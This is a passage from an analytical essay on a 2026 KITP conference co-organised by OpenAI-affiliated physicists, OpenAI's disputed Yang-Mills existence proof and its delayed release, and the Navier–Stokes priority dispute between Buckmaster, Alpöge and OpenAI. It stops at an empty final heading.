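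At least two of the organisers had formed their views on AI before they took their posts. Strominger changed his mind when a model solved his problem. *中科大少年班天才离职OpenAI，哈佛史上最年轻华人正教授，只待了5个月* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that Yin told Harvard's student newspaper in April that he knew of no human intellectual ability that AI could not reproduce, and estimated that it had made his research coding at least 100 times faster. In September, while at OpenAI, he publicly endorsed a reply to the mathematicians who had warned about the rush of AI results. That position suited his employer, but it was also consistent with what he had said in April. Selection is probably the bigger worry. OpenAI is likely to attract theorists who already think well of its models, and doubters may get less of a hearing at a conference that such theorists organise.

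### What disclosure rules ask for

The usual conflict-of-interest rules barely cover conference organisers. The University of California normally requires faculty to get approval before taking outside employment and to report it each year. The National Science Foundation requires universities to collect declarations from the researchers it funds. It has long set the threshold at $10,000 a year in outside pay, so even a modest fee from OpenAI could count if it bore on the funded work. But these declarations go to the university, not the public, so the organisers could all have filed every form correctly without other physicists learning of any ties to OpenAI. It is not known whether they did file them correctly.

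Physics journals come closer to what the critics want, because readers can see what authors disclose. Authors list their affiliations, and many journals also ask them to declare financial interests related to the work. The title page of Craig's chiral-fermion paper, which came out earlier in October, gives his affiliations as KITP, Santa Barbara's physics department and OpenAI. Physicists are evidently used to disclosing such a post when they publish a calculation, and disclosure matters more when the subject is relations between physicists and the labs.

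Medicine does have rules for organisers. In the United States, accredited courses for doctors must tell participants, before teaching starts, about any relevant financial ties between the planners and companies that make medical products. Craig's remark in the opening session would only just have met that deadline. The rules also generally bar those companies' employees from planning courses. An equivalent rule for this conference would have excluded Roberts and possibly some of the visiting scientists.

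## Whether the conference was unusually closed

Woit and his commenters complained that KITP did not advertise the conference or record its sessions on relations with the labs, that outsiders could not register, that nobody published the schedule or the participants' names beforehand, and that the organisers bypassed the usual queue. Nearly all of this seems accurate. Whether the conference was unusually closed depends on which KITP events one compares it with, and Woit probably chose the wrong ones.

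### What kind of event it was

The conference's web address ends in "m26", while those of KITP's other 2026 conferences end in "c26". The "m" almost certainly stands for "miniprogram", a category that KITP lists separately from programs and conferences in its index of recorded talks.

At least one KITP miniprogram has been open to outsiders. The organisers of the 2015 *Workshop for Theorists at Undergraduate Institutions* invited applications from any theoretical physicist at a mainly undergraduate institution. More recently, though, KITP seems to have used the category for rapid-response workshops. All four miniprograms in its index for 2017 to 2023 are also on its list of past rapid-response workshops, as is a spring 2026 workshop on nuclear clocks, which also had the "m26" code. The October conference is not on that list, but the list covers only some past workshops, so the best guess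 is still that the conference is a rapid-response workshop.

The closest precedent is a two-week rapid-response workshop in early 2023 on muon colliders, a proposed type of particle accelerator. Craig was the local organiser, and the workshop covered both physics and what particle physicists should ask for next. Federico Meloni, another coordinator, described it in *KITP Muon Collider workshop* (2023) as having restricted participation and fewer than 30 people. KITP paid for their accommodation and gave each an office, and the plan was for about one talk and one discussion a day.

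### Publicity, admission and speed

Woit was probably right that the October conference had never appeared on KITP's list of forthcoming conferences. In early August, KITP's *Future Conferences* list had fifteen entries, running from the end of that month to November 2027, each with a registration link, and the October conference was not among them. One entry was "Artificial Intelligence at the Quantum Frontier", a four-day conference that anyone could sign up for, which began three weeks before the invitation-only one. But the omission is a weak complaint, since KITP would have no reason to put a workshop on a list of conferences. The October conference also had its own brief public page at least six weeks before it began.

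An anonymous commenter claimed that people could attend only by invitation. This fits the archived copy of the conference page, which gave no way to register, and Meloni's description of how rapid-response workshops normally work. So KITP did nothing unusual by limiting who could come. However, on the page for its 2023 *Muon Collider Workshop*, KITP told people who could not attend that they could ask for a Zoom link to all the talks and discussions. Its page for the October conference has no such offer.

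The complaint about speed comes from a commenter who gave no evidence, and it is weak anyway because rapid-response workshops exist to avoid the long wait for ordinary programs. According to Meloni, the 2023 workshop began when KITP became interested in muon colliders because they had featured so strongly in US particle physicists' latest planning exercise. Craig then assembled a team of coordinators, who applied to KITP and got its approval. If the October conference began the same way, KITP's leaders may have wanted a meeting on AI before there was a team to run it. That would make it less likely that the idea came from OpenAI, but nobody has said how the conference started.

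The missing schedule is a better complaint, and the archived page supports it. It is the clearest way in which the October conference was more closed than similar KITP events. For the muon collider workshop, KITP published a day-by-day schedule with speakers' names, on a page that still describes the workshop as a future event. KITP's schedule pages for its 2025 program on AI and for the nuclear clock workshop also link to lists of participants. The October organisers must have had a schedule by the time the conference opened, even if they settled it at the last minute, but it did not appear until about ten days after the conference ended.

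### The unrecorded sessions

Woit's most detailed complaint is about recordings. He counted two recorded panels and six unrecorded discussions, including the ones on relations with the labs. An OpenAI employee spoke at only one of the single-speaker sessions, and that session was also labeled a "discussion" and had no video. Woit then checked the schedules of the previous ten KITP conferences and found several discussion sessions, all of which KITP had posted videos of.

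Craig answered that KITP's policy is not to record discussions, but KITP's *Speaker's Guide* does not mention such a rule. It says that KITP hosts about 1,000 talks a year and traditionally records them all, though speakers can opt out, ask for edits or have a video embargoed. It also asks speakers to keep their microphones on during the discussion after a talk. A separate discussion session is not exactly a talk, so Craig may have been describing a custom that KITP has not written down, at least in that guide.

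KITP's practice at comparable events mostly supports him. KITP's *Generative AI for High & Low Energy Physics* (2025), the schedule of its seven-week program on AI, has videos for 41 of the 43 talks but none for the two sessions called "Discussion", on 3 and 10 December. According to KITP's *Thorium-229 Nuclear Clocks* (2026), KITP recorded all 29 talks at the nuclear clock workshop, including one called "Density Functional Theory and Discussion", but not the closing discussion.

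So Woit and Craig could both be right. KITP appears to film almost everything at its conferences, including the director's welcome at *Frontiers of Programmable Quantum Dynamics* (2025) and *Beyond Gate-Based Quantum Computing* (2026). At programs and workshops, it usually doesn't film the discussions. Two programs and workshops are a small sample, but they are better evidence about this event than ten conferences.

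The number of speakers is also an ordinary reason to treat panels and discussions differently. According to its *Recording Policy*, ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, records talks by default, and records panels if it is streaming them live or the organisers ask. It does not record discussion sessions, because too many people speak in them. ICERM needs a signed release from everyone on a panel, and these are much easier to get from a handful of people on a stage than from a whole room.

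The OpenAI employee may have been leading a group discussion, though the session looks more suspicious because Woit counted it as a talk by one person. KITP's schedule for 10 December 2025 names only Savannah Thais of Hunter College, next to the word "Discussion", but Thais was leading a conversation among more than 20 people.

If the session was a talk, "discussion" would have been a misleading label, and KITP's policy on discussions would not have been the real reason for the missing video. The employee could have used KITP's opt-out, or OpenAI could have forbidden a recording. ICERM agrees not to film speakers whose employers ban recorded talks if it has a day's notice. The only talk in KITP's 2025 program with neither a video nor an embargo notice was by Anna Golubeva of Zyphra, an AI company, but KITP did post a video of a talk by François Charton of Axiom, another AI company.

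Even if KITP followed its policy exactly, somebody chose to hold the sessions on relations with the labs as discussions rather than panels. Open conversation suits that subject, but the organisers could have started with a short recorded panel, in which a few physicists and lab employees set out their positions, and then turned the cameras off. Organisers evidently have some freedom over what is recorded, because Meloni reported that those of the 2023 workshop left a panel unrecorded so that people could speak freely.

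In one respect, KITP recorded more than usual in October. It filmed and published the introduction, in which Craig disclosed the organisers' positions, whereas it has no videos of the seven "Welcome and Introductions" sessions in its 2025 program on AI or the two introductory sessions at the nuclear clock workshop. Craig also explained the recording arrangements, so he presumably knew he was on camera. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the connection to OpenAI. More likely, the organisers didn't think people outside the room needed to be told in advance.

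### What privacy gained and what it cost

The organisers of the 2023 workshop kept a session off camera but did not shut everyone else out. They published the names of the eight members of the closing panel and asked them for both critical and supportive views on whether a muon collider was feasible. Outsiders could ask for a Zoom link, and the organisers promised a transcript. Within three weeks of the workshop's end, *Physicists gather to chart a path* (Tasoff, 2023), an article from the university's news office, reported that participants had formed a group to prepare advice for the two panels then planning the future of US particle physics.

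It is less clear that turning off the cameras made people franker. Meloni wrote that the "opponents" on the panel "did not 'oppose' much", and doubted that the session would help with sceptics. The opponents may simply have agreed, or the audience on Zoom may have kept them polite.

Physicists probably had more to gain from privacy in October 2026. Many reportedly worried that people connected to the labs would take their ideas, and the labs' employees would have had secrets to protect too. A physicist who depends on a company for access to its models may also hesitate to criticise it in a public video.

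Woit compared the conference with a one-day event on mathematics, physics and AI at the Simons Center at Stony Brook University on 30 October. The videos of that event are public, which he attributed to its organisers not being from OpenAI. But OpenAI collaborated on IPAM's event in March, and Craig's talk there is also public, so the company's involvement doesn't by itself prevent talks from being made public. Neither event is closely comparable to the KITP discussions, because people giving a public talk can decide beforehand what to leave out.

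The Curve, another 2026 conference on AI, is a better comparison because it used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. At KITP, this rule would have let participants tell their colleagues what the labs had offered and what physicists had asked for. It is not known whether the October participants agreed to any rule about sharing what was said.

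The Chatham House rule has two drawbacks for a meeting like this one. In a group of a few dozen theorists who know one another's views, colleagues can often guess who said what. The rule also hides speakers' affiliations, which readers would most want to know. They would weigh an argument for trusting OpenAI differently if it came from one of the company's visiting scientists than if it came from a physicist with no company post. The organisers could have adapted the rule by keeping names private but letting people say whether a speaker worked for an AI lab.

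Participants in KITP's 2025 program had already written a summary of one discussion. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers the discussion that Thais led in December. It lists only the nine participants who agreed to be named and attributes no opinion to anyone, but it still records some disagreement. One proposal was that humans should do all peer review, AI should check only the logic, and journals should not publish research an AI could do alone. The reply was that this was too simple, because many physicists already use AI in their work, and research that an AI could do might still be useful.

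A similar summary of the October discussions could have covered what physicists wanted from the labs, what the labs' employees said they could provide, and where the physicists disagreed among themselves. It could also have recorded any promises and how many participants worked for a lab. The summary could have included all of this without publishing half-finished research ideas, which would have protected the physicists who worried about losing them.

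A summary is a poorer record than a video because its writer chooses what to include, and outsiders might not trust one written only by OpenAI's visiting scientists. Thais and colleagues took about five months to publish theirs, so a summary of the October discussions could still appear. It would be useful to both the organisers and their critics if several participants without ties to a lab helped to write it. If the organisers let physicists criticise OpenAI freely in those sessions, they currently have no public record to show it.

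## The Yang-Mills announcement three days later

According to OpenAI, it had a finished proof about Yang-Mills theory almost six weeks before the KITP conference. It announced the proof on the Monday after the conference closed. Woit presumes that some people at the conference knew the announcement was coming and could not talk about it, which is plausible given OpenAI's dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
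|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 9 September | OpenAI's models produce a written proof that Yang-Mills theory exists |
| 18 September | The models produce a proof for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force |
| 16 October | OpenAI finishes the Lean version of the Yang-Mills proof |
| 23 October | The KITP conference ends |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the results and names the five shepherds |
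| 10 November | The shepherds declare themselves satisfied, and release the Lean code at about the same time |
| Late November | The shepherds release the 1,147-page written proof |

OpenAI said it held the result back until the Lean version was ready, because the proof was long and complicated. This accounts for most of the delay. The remaining ten days would have given the company time to recruit the shepherds.

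Probably no one planned the conference around the proof. KITP's conference page was online by 9 September, the day the models produced the proof. OpenAI also announced major results in mathematics and computer science on 26 October, so the physics conference probably had little to do with OpenAI's choice of date.

A rival effort by Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Ethan Sussman may have mattered more. They had been posting their work on the problem, and according to Woit, they had about a thousand pages on a three-dimensional version of the theory and tens of thousands of unchecked pages on the four-dimensional one. Matt von Hippel, the former physicist who set AI companies the nine-loop challenge, pointed out in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) that OpenAI's timeline puts its result before the pair posted theirs.

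### What it means for the theory to exist

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their theory in 1954. It generalises electromagnetism, in which a single field A carries the force and does not act on itself. Yang-Mills theories for the nuclear forces have several such fields, which do act on one another. Schematically, the strength of the field is

F = (rates of change of A) + g × (products of A with A),

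where g sets how strong the interaction is. Electromagnetism has only the first term.

To get predictions from the quantum version, physicists average over every possible configuration of the fields, giving each one a weight. But space and time contain infinitely many points, so the average involves infinitely many variables, and nobody had shown that it has a definite value. Physicists get round this with approximations and computer simulations that work extremely well. Mathematicians want a construction without approximations, which would go roughly like this:

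1. Replace spacetime with a four-dimensional grid of spacing a, inside a box of side L.
2. Put a matrix on each link between neighbouring grid points. Multiplying the matrices around a small square gives the field strength there. The average is now an ordinary integral over a finite number of variables.
3. Shrink a towards zero, adjusting g along the way so that predictions at ordinary distances stay the same.
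4. Let L grow without limit, so that the theory fills all of space.
5. Show that the result obeys a standard list of axioms for quantum field theories.
6. Show that its particles really interact.

The number of variables grows quickly as the grid gets finer. A grid with ten points along each side has 10,000 points and 40,000 links. For the strong force, each link's matrix takes eight numbers to specify, for 320,000 variables in total. Halving the spacing multiplies this by 16, to about five million. The main reason to expect that shrinking the spacing will work is that the strong force gets weaker at short distances, a discovery for which Gross shared a Nobel Prize.

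The axioms require, among other things, that no direction in spacetime is special (which is false on a grid), that probabilities are never negative, and that events very far apart have almost no influence on each other, a property physicists call clustering. The check for interactions matters because a long construction could end in a theory of particles that don't interact. One commenter on Woit's blog raised this danger and said he knew of no standard list of tests for whether a construction had produced Yang-Mills theory.

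Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University did much of the work on shrinking the grid spacing in the 1980s. He averaged the fields over small blocks of grid points, which gives an equivalent but more complicated theory on a coarser grid, and repeated this many times. If each round doubles the spacing, a grid a thousand times finer than the scale of interest needs about ten rounds. A finer grid needs more, and Balaban had to show that the errors stay under control for any number of rounds.

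Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof builds on these techniques. Witten told the newspaper that Balaban's programme had no obvious "showstoppers" but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. That estimate may be a little optimistic about the last stage, because Balaban worked in a box of fixed size, and Witten and Arthur Jaffe wrote in the official description of the problem that existing methods did not suggest how to make the box infinite.

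Woit first guessed that OpenAI had proved existence only in a small box and was hiding this, but he seems to have been wrong. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* (2026) describes the accompanying paper as dealing with the infinite-volume limit, although it does not prove that there is only one such limit. Woit's later and better objection is about this gap.

### What the checked theorem states

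The Lean version is about a million lines long. A computer has checked every step, so the theorem is proved. People still dispute whether the theorem matches what mathematicians meant by the existence of Yang-Mills theory.

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a separate public project to write the prize problems in Lean, shows how far a formal statement can be from the physics it is meant to describe. Its contributors warn that their Yang-Mills statement is only a sketch. It leaves out so much of the physics that a two-dimensional toy model satisfies it, and until September 2026 it also contained a contradiction, so no theory could have satisfied it. Even a flawless proof of that statement would establish nothing about the strong force. OpenAI's code is different, but someone who understood the physics still had to read its definitions.

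Mint reported that the shepherds checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem and judged that OpenAI's model had solved the existence part. They did not vouch for the written argument, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it. It was sensible to focus on the correspondence, which only people could check, because Lean had already checked the logic.

Woit thinks they were too generous. The official problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part, unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". According to Woit, OpenAI has produced exactly the kind of existence result that Jaffe and Witten excluded.

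Compactness here means an argument that a limit exists because the quantities involved stay bounded. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, ... is bounded, and by a standard theorem every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. The odd-numbered terms converge to +1 and the even-numbered terms to −1, but the whole sequence has no limit, so anyone who refers to "the limit" has to specify which terms they kept.

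Something similar happens on the grid. For any closed loop, one can multiply the matrices around it, add up the diagonal entries of the product, divide by the size of the matrix and average the real part. The result always lies between −1 and +1, however fine the grid or large the box, so it must converge along some sequence of ever finer grids and ever larger boxes. The results for a second loop converge along a subsequence of that sequence, and continuing this way gives a single sequence that works for an infinite list of loops.

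This argument uses almost nothing about Yang-Mills theory, so it proves little on its own. The averages might all converge to zero, or a different sequence of grids might lead to a different theory. OpenAI's proof must do much more, because otherwise it would not need Balaban's methods. But if its last step relies on compactness, it shows that at least one limit exists, but not that the limit is unique.

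This matters in physical systems such as magnets. Below a certain temperature, if the edges of a block of iron all point the same way, up or down, the middle will be magnetised that way too, however large the block is. Alternating the edges between up and down as the block grows gives a sequence much like +1, −1, +1, −1. Most physicists would expect Yang-Mills theory to have a single limit, but this has to be proved.

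A mass gap would help a lot here. It means the lightest particle in the theory has a mass m greater than zero, so the influence of one point on another at distance r falls off roughly as e^(−mr). If this held with the same m in every box, the edges of a large box would hardly affect the middle. Gluons have no mass in the basic equations, but simulations show them binding into massive "glueballs". OpenAI's work does not prove that there is a mass gap, so the second half of the prize problem remains open.

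Whether OpenAI has solved the first half depends partly on how one reads the phrase "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". Woit takes it to require a mass gap or something comparable. On a more lenient reading, proving the axioms for every possible limit would be enough. Some axioms are much easier to prove than others. A limit of non-negative numbers is never negative, so positivity carries over from the grid automatically, but clustering and full rotational symmetry do not.

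Jaffe and Witten wrote the exclusion, so they are well placed to interpret it. Jaffe is one of the five shepherds, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Neither appears to have answered Woit's point directly, but they presumably remembered their own rule. Woit is right that OpenAI should have explained in its announcement what it had not proved. He is less convincing when he says it is "simply untrue" that the work solves half the problem, because that depends on a judgement about which experts differ.

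von Hippel had expected this kind of trouble. He had thought that AI would not tackle Yang-Mills soon, because the difficulty was partly social: somebody had to persuade everyone else that a particular construction counted. After the announcement he wrote that he was probably wrong, but the argument since then suggests that he had a point.

Physicists also disagree about how much the result matters. Witten doubts it will change how they work and guesses a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off". Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, told Head Topics that the model had a known theory, an existing strategy and a way to check each line. He thought quantum gravity, where nobody agrees on what to prove, was a very different kind of problem.

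von Hippel was more hopeful. Physicists have usually ignored rigorous mathematics because it arrives too late to help them, he argued, but AI has made it fast. Once somebody has written a theory's axioms in Lean, a company can train models on it with automatic checking. He suggested that this might eventually settle some theoretical disputes about quantum gravity, and saw the mass gap as the first test.

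### Quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model

OpenAI's announcement went beyond pure Yang-Mills theory, which contains no matter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* (2026) quotes the company as claiming a rigorous existence proof for theories that include quantum chromodynamics and "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". These claims should be treated separately, because OpenAI's timeline shows a finished Lean version only for pure Yang-Mills theory.

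Quantum chromodynamics adds quarks to the Yang-Mills theory of the strong force. Putting quarks on a grid in the obvious way produces 16 copies of each. OpenAI's text uses a standard remedy called Wilson fermions, which makes the 15 unwanted copies so heavy that they drop out as the grid gets finer. Woit complained that the material doesn't address the physics people care about, such as why quarks never appear alone or why the particles called pions are so light. He is right, but an existence proof would be valuable even without these explanations.

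His objection to the Standard Model claim is much stronger. The theory in OpenAI's text has the symmetry group SU(5), which physicists have used since the 1970s to try to unify the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. SU(5) has 24 force-carrying fields (5² − 1), while the Standard Model has 12, eight for the strong force and four for the other two. A realistic SU(5) theory therefore needs a way to make the other 12 too heavy for experiments to have detected. It also needs a Higgs field to give mass to electrons, quarks and the carriers of the weak force.

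According to Woit, OpenAI's version has no Higgs field and nothing that would break either symmetry. He added that even the simplest SU(5) theory with Higgs fields disagrees with experiment. It predicts that protons decay much faster than the experimental limits allow.

The phrase "completion of the Standard Model" was badly misleading, because hardly any reader would have guessed that the Higgs field was missing. OpenAI could point out that it claimed a proof only for "certain" theories with gauge fields and fermions, and that a Higgs field is neither. The matter particles of the Standard Model also fit into SU(5), and a proof that such a theory exists would be an achievement, because handedness makes these particles hard to put on a grid. Woit called the phrase "simply fraudulent", which implies an intention to deceive, but he has no direct evidence of that. He had also taken only a quick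 look at the text when he judged the SU(5) part to be probably worthless.

The shepherds have helped less with the other two theories than with pure Yang-Mills theory. They provided nothing on either when they released the Lean code in November. They later published assessments of both, which Woit called "highly incomplete".

### The quarrel over withholding the proof

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) explains that OpenAI handled its three announcements of 26 October differently. It simply published the mathematics. For the computer science result, it published the model's output and asked a group of experts to explain it. For the physics, it gave everything to the shepherds and let them decide when to release it.

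von Hippel thought that OpenAI had approached Gross to win the approval of a pillar of theoretical physics, since Gross is not known for this kind of mathematics. Gross then put together the group. Jaffe is a leading figure in the rigorous construction of quantum field theories, and Michael Douglas has followed progress on the Yang-Mills problem for twenty years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are mathematically strong physicists with no obvious direct connection to it. Woit considered Jaffe the only real expert of the five on rigorous constructions.

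AGMAI, which soon called for the proof's release, had a very different relationship with OpenAI. In September the company was deciding how to publish the many results from an internal model it had begun training in August. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that the results included solutions to more than 100 long-standing problems and that the pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, and invited others to join.

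The nine members include Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. On its website, AGMAI explains OpenAI's part in its origins and says that its members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, added that OpenAI had not contacted all nine, that nobody else joins their conversations and that they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support. The group faced much the same suspicion as the KITP organisers and responded by publishing these details at the start.

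Before the Yang-Mills announcement, AGMAI had published recommendations on the responsible release of AI-generated mathematics. Woit praised them in *A Modest Proposal* (2026), particularly the request that companies release details of how their models got their results. AGMAI's call for the immediate release of the Yang-Mills proof was consistent with its earlier position, but it had no way to make OpenAI or the shepherds comply.

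The shepherds first said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof, Hindustan Times reported. They later added that they had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's claim, and had felt responsible for checking it before passing it on. They compared this to how preprint server moderators look at papers before other scientists can read them.

Von Hippel noted that OpenAI's earlier AI-generated papers had been poorly written, and that only experts in physics could tell whether the theorem was really about Yang-Mills theory. A short, reliable explanation would have saved other physicists a lot of time.

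But OpenAI had already told the world about the result. One of Woit's commenters answered the comparison with moderators by pointing out that moderators do not post a paper's title and abstract while holding back the paper. By keeping the proof to themselves, the shepherds stopped other people from testing a doubtful claim that was already public. The "completion of the Standard Model" went unexamined for about a month, although anyone who knew the subject could have noticed the missing Higgs field within hours.

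The computer science result also shows that careful checking did not require secrecy. The result refuted a hypothesis proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who led the group of experts on it. They could work on their explanation while everyone else read the model's output.

The arrangement for credit may have made the secrecy look worse. Engadget reported that OpenAI would seek no academic credit for the discoveries, and that the expert groups would get credit for the explanations they wrote. This is a reasonable reward for tedious work, but it also meant that the shepherds stood to gain from having the only copy of the proofs, whether or not this influenced them. Woit complained in *Getting Access* that they were keeping the proofs secret "for their own use".

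von Hippel had suggested, half-jokingly, that the shepherds release the Lean code and keep the paper, so that people could work out the argument from the code. In November they did exactly this. According to Woit, other groups had AI agents turning the code into readable documents within hours, and published the results. After that there was little reason left to withhold OpenAI's own text.

A large group of prominent theorists had also objected by then. In late November the shepherds released the full text and their assessments, still defending the original decision but acknowledging the controversy. OpenAI shares the blame for the delay. It could have published the output on the first day, as it did for computer science, but it left the decision to the shepherds.

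### Who at the conference could have known

Woit has not said whom he meant, and has not produced a document or a witness showing that any of the six organisers knew about the proof. None of the six appears to have confirmed or denied knowing about it.

Roberts is the most likely to have known, because he is a physicist on OpenAI's staff and the company had held the proof since 9 September. Woit thinks one or more physicists probably helped to produce the material and decided to promote it, although none has put their name to it. OpenAI would very likely have asked its own physicists about a result on quantum chromodynamics before announcing it. But the company is large and may have told only a few people.

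Craig's October paper on chiral fermions gives a more specific reason to wonder about him. It also uses SU(5), and Woit assumes that OpenAI's SU(5) material builds on it. Craig left open whether his theory has a proper limit as the grid spacing goes to zero, and OpenAI's model later addressed that question. Roberts, Qi and Silverstein had also encouraged or discussed Craig's project. It would be a little surprising if nobody at OpenAI had mentioned the follow-up to any of them.

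This evidence is still circumstantial. Craig's paper was public, so OpenAI's researchers could have given it to a model without telling him. He also did his work with GPT-6 Astra, while the Yang-Mills proof came from an unreleased model. The evidence is even weaker for Strominger and Yin, whose known work with OpenAI's models was on other subjects.

The best evidence that somebody at KITP knew about the proof beforehand concerns Gross, a permanent member of KITP who was not an organiser of the conference. OpenAI named him and the other four shepherds on 26 October. He must have agreed by then, and he had to find colleagues first, so OpenAI probably approached him during the week of the conference or earlier. Woit's account of the conference does not mention him, and nothing suggests that he discussed the proof with the organisers.

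If some organisers knew, they may have kept quiet because companies normally require staff and visitors to keep unpublished results confidential, rather than to help OpenAI or mislead the other participants. Somebody could also have told the room in confidence during the discussions on relations with the labs, which nobody recorded.

If they did know, their silence would have made those discussions less useful. How a lab should release a major physics result was about to become an urgent question, and the theorists in Santa Barbara could have warned OpenAI that giving one small group control of the proof would cause an uproar. An organiser bound by confidentiality could still have told participants that OpenAI had relevant unpublished results, or let somebody else lead the discussion.

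## Who gets to use the strongest models

Woit wrote in *Getting Access*, his post of about 19 November, that he had heard the KITP conference had led to a small, secret group of US theorists, including some who had attended. The group, whose members work on quantum gravity and quantum field theory, reportedly had a Slack channel and was arranging preferred access to models and computing power from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He was told it had also formed a committee to consider letting in theorists from other countries, and hoped eventually to create something open to many more people.

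### What is known about the group

Better evidence came within days, when Woit reported in an update on the blog page headed *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory* that the group now had a website, a mission statement and a name, the Alignment Institute for Fundamental Science. The institute, which did not name its members, was still a pilot for a small group studying quantum gravity and strongly interacting quantum field theory. It promised to expand soon and eventually to provide "broad access to AI resources".

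So a group like the one Woit had heard about exists, and he was right about its subject and its plans to grow. His other details still depend on unnamed sources, because the website text he quoted doesn't mention KITP, the three labs or a restriction to US theorists. It is also unknown whether any of the conference's organisers belong to the group.

If the group really is negotiating with all three labs, that is slight evidence against the idea that the conference served OpenAI, because a company trying to tie leading theorists to its own models would be unlikely to welcome a plan that also sent them to its rivals.

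The restriction to US theorists is harder to defend. Many KITP visitors and many quantum gravity researchers come from other countries. The labs' legal or security rules might explain the restriction, but Woit gave no reason for it.

Participants reportedly kept people connected to the labs out of the "academics only" sessions for fear of losing their ideas, and then some of them asked the same labs for help. Both make sense if they worried that the labs had better tools, since a theorist with the same model as a lab is harder to overtake. But physicists who use a lab's model still risk exposing their ideas, because everything they type into it goes to the company's computers.

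### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute among mathematicians six weeks before the conference showed how such a loss might happen. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but did this in his spare time, had spent about a year studying whether a smooth fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations predict infinite speed at some point after a finite time. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Buckmaster paid for the computing himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). On 15 August they obtained blowup proofs for equations closely related to Navier–Stokes, and a week later they verified the proofs in Lean. Buckmaster thought the AI-written text was horrendous and planned to rewrite it before publishing.

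Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it heard rumours on Tuesday 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. By the company's account, it then set an internal model to work on all the open ones. The agents had a Navier–Stokes solution on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started.

Buckmaster had meanwhile heard that people were crediting Anthropic with a major result. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the project was private. The mathematician asked for details, replied that "it would be useful to avoid competing" and offered him computing time. Three days later Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had its own proof. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* gives Buckmaster's account of the offer that followed. He could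 write the paper announcing the full result if he acknowledged that an OpenAI model had solved the problem, but Alpöge could not be a co-author. Buckmaster refused, and on 7 September he published a statement and 245 pages of rough drafts. OpenAI announced its proof the next day.

The two sides had proved different things. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, Buckmaster and Alpöge showed that a smooth outside push can make a frictionless fluid blow up. OpenAI's agents proved that such a fluid can blow up without a push, and then proved that a push can cause a blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The prize rules allow a push. Terence Tao of UCLA thought Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the prize problem but were close enough that finishing looked feasible.

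If OpenAI's dates are accurate, counting back 88 hours from 5 September puts the agents' start on 1 September or early on 2 September, so Buckmaster's email of 3 September did not prompt the effort. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the agents solved the frictionless problem after roughly 50 hours, and that this persuaded the company to turn to Navier–Stokes. That decision would have come on 3 or 4 September, at about the time Buckmaster wrote, but no public evidence shows that his email affected it.

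Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing a rumour, and the company has said it later realised that the rumour was connected to Alpöge. It is much less clear what the rumour contained. Woit had heard that Alpöge told Anthropic colleagues the pair were close to a solution, and that this news reached OpenAI, possibly with something about their methods. This is also hearsay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "rumors on the internet", but Woit wrote on the blog page *AI and Chiral Fermions* that the earliest online rumour he could find dated from 4 September. OpenAI already had its information on 1 September, so it probably came through private conversation.

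Buckmaster also suspected a more direct route. He and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, so he asked OpenAI whether its model had seen them, and the company said the model did not look up user data. Willison quotes him as saying that when he then asked about training, he "did not get an answer". Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all of them.

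The best evidence for a leak is that both sides used a smooth push, which Buckmaster said almost nobody else was doing. But the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach over several years, and the official problem explicitly allows it. Ten thousand agents looking for the easiest way to satisfy the prize rules could well have found it on their own. No one has proved that OpenAI's model used anything from the pair's drafts.

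Physicists had reason to worry even if all of OpenAI's denials are true. By the company's own account, a rumour that somebody had solved a famous problem was enough to make it spend heavily on the same problem and finish within days. A theorist at KITP could therefore be scooped without revealing any technical idea, just by letting people from a lab know which problem was close to being solved. Understanding AI argued that if this kind of scooping became normal, it would push mathematicians to hide their unfinished work. The "academics only" sessions look like a mild form of that secrecy.

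### When privileged access matters

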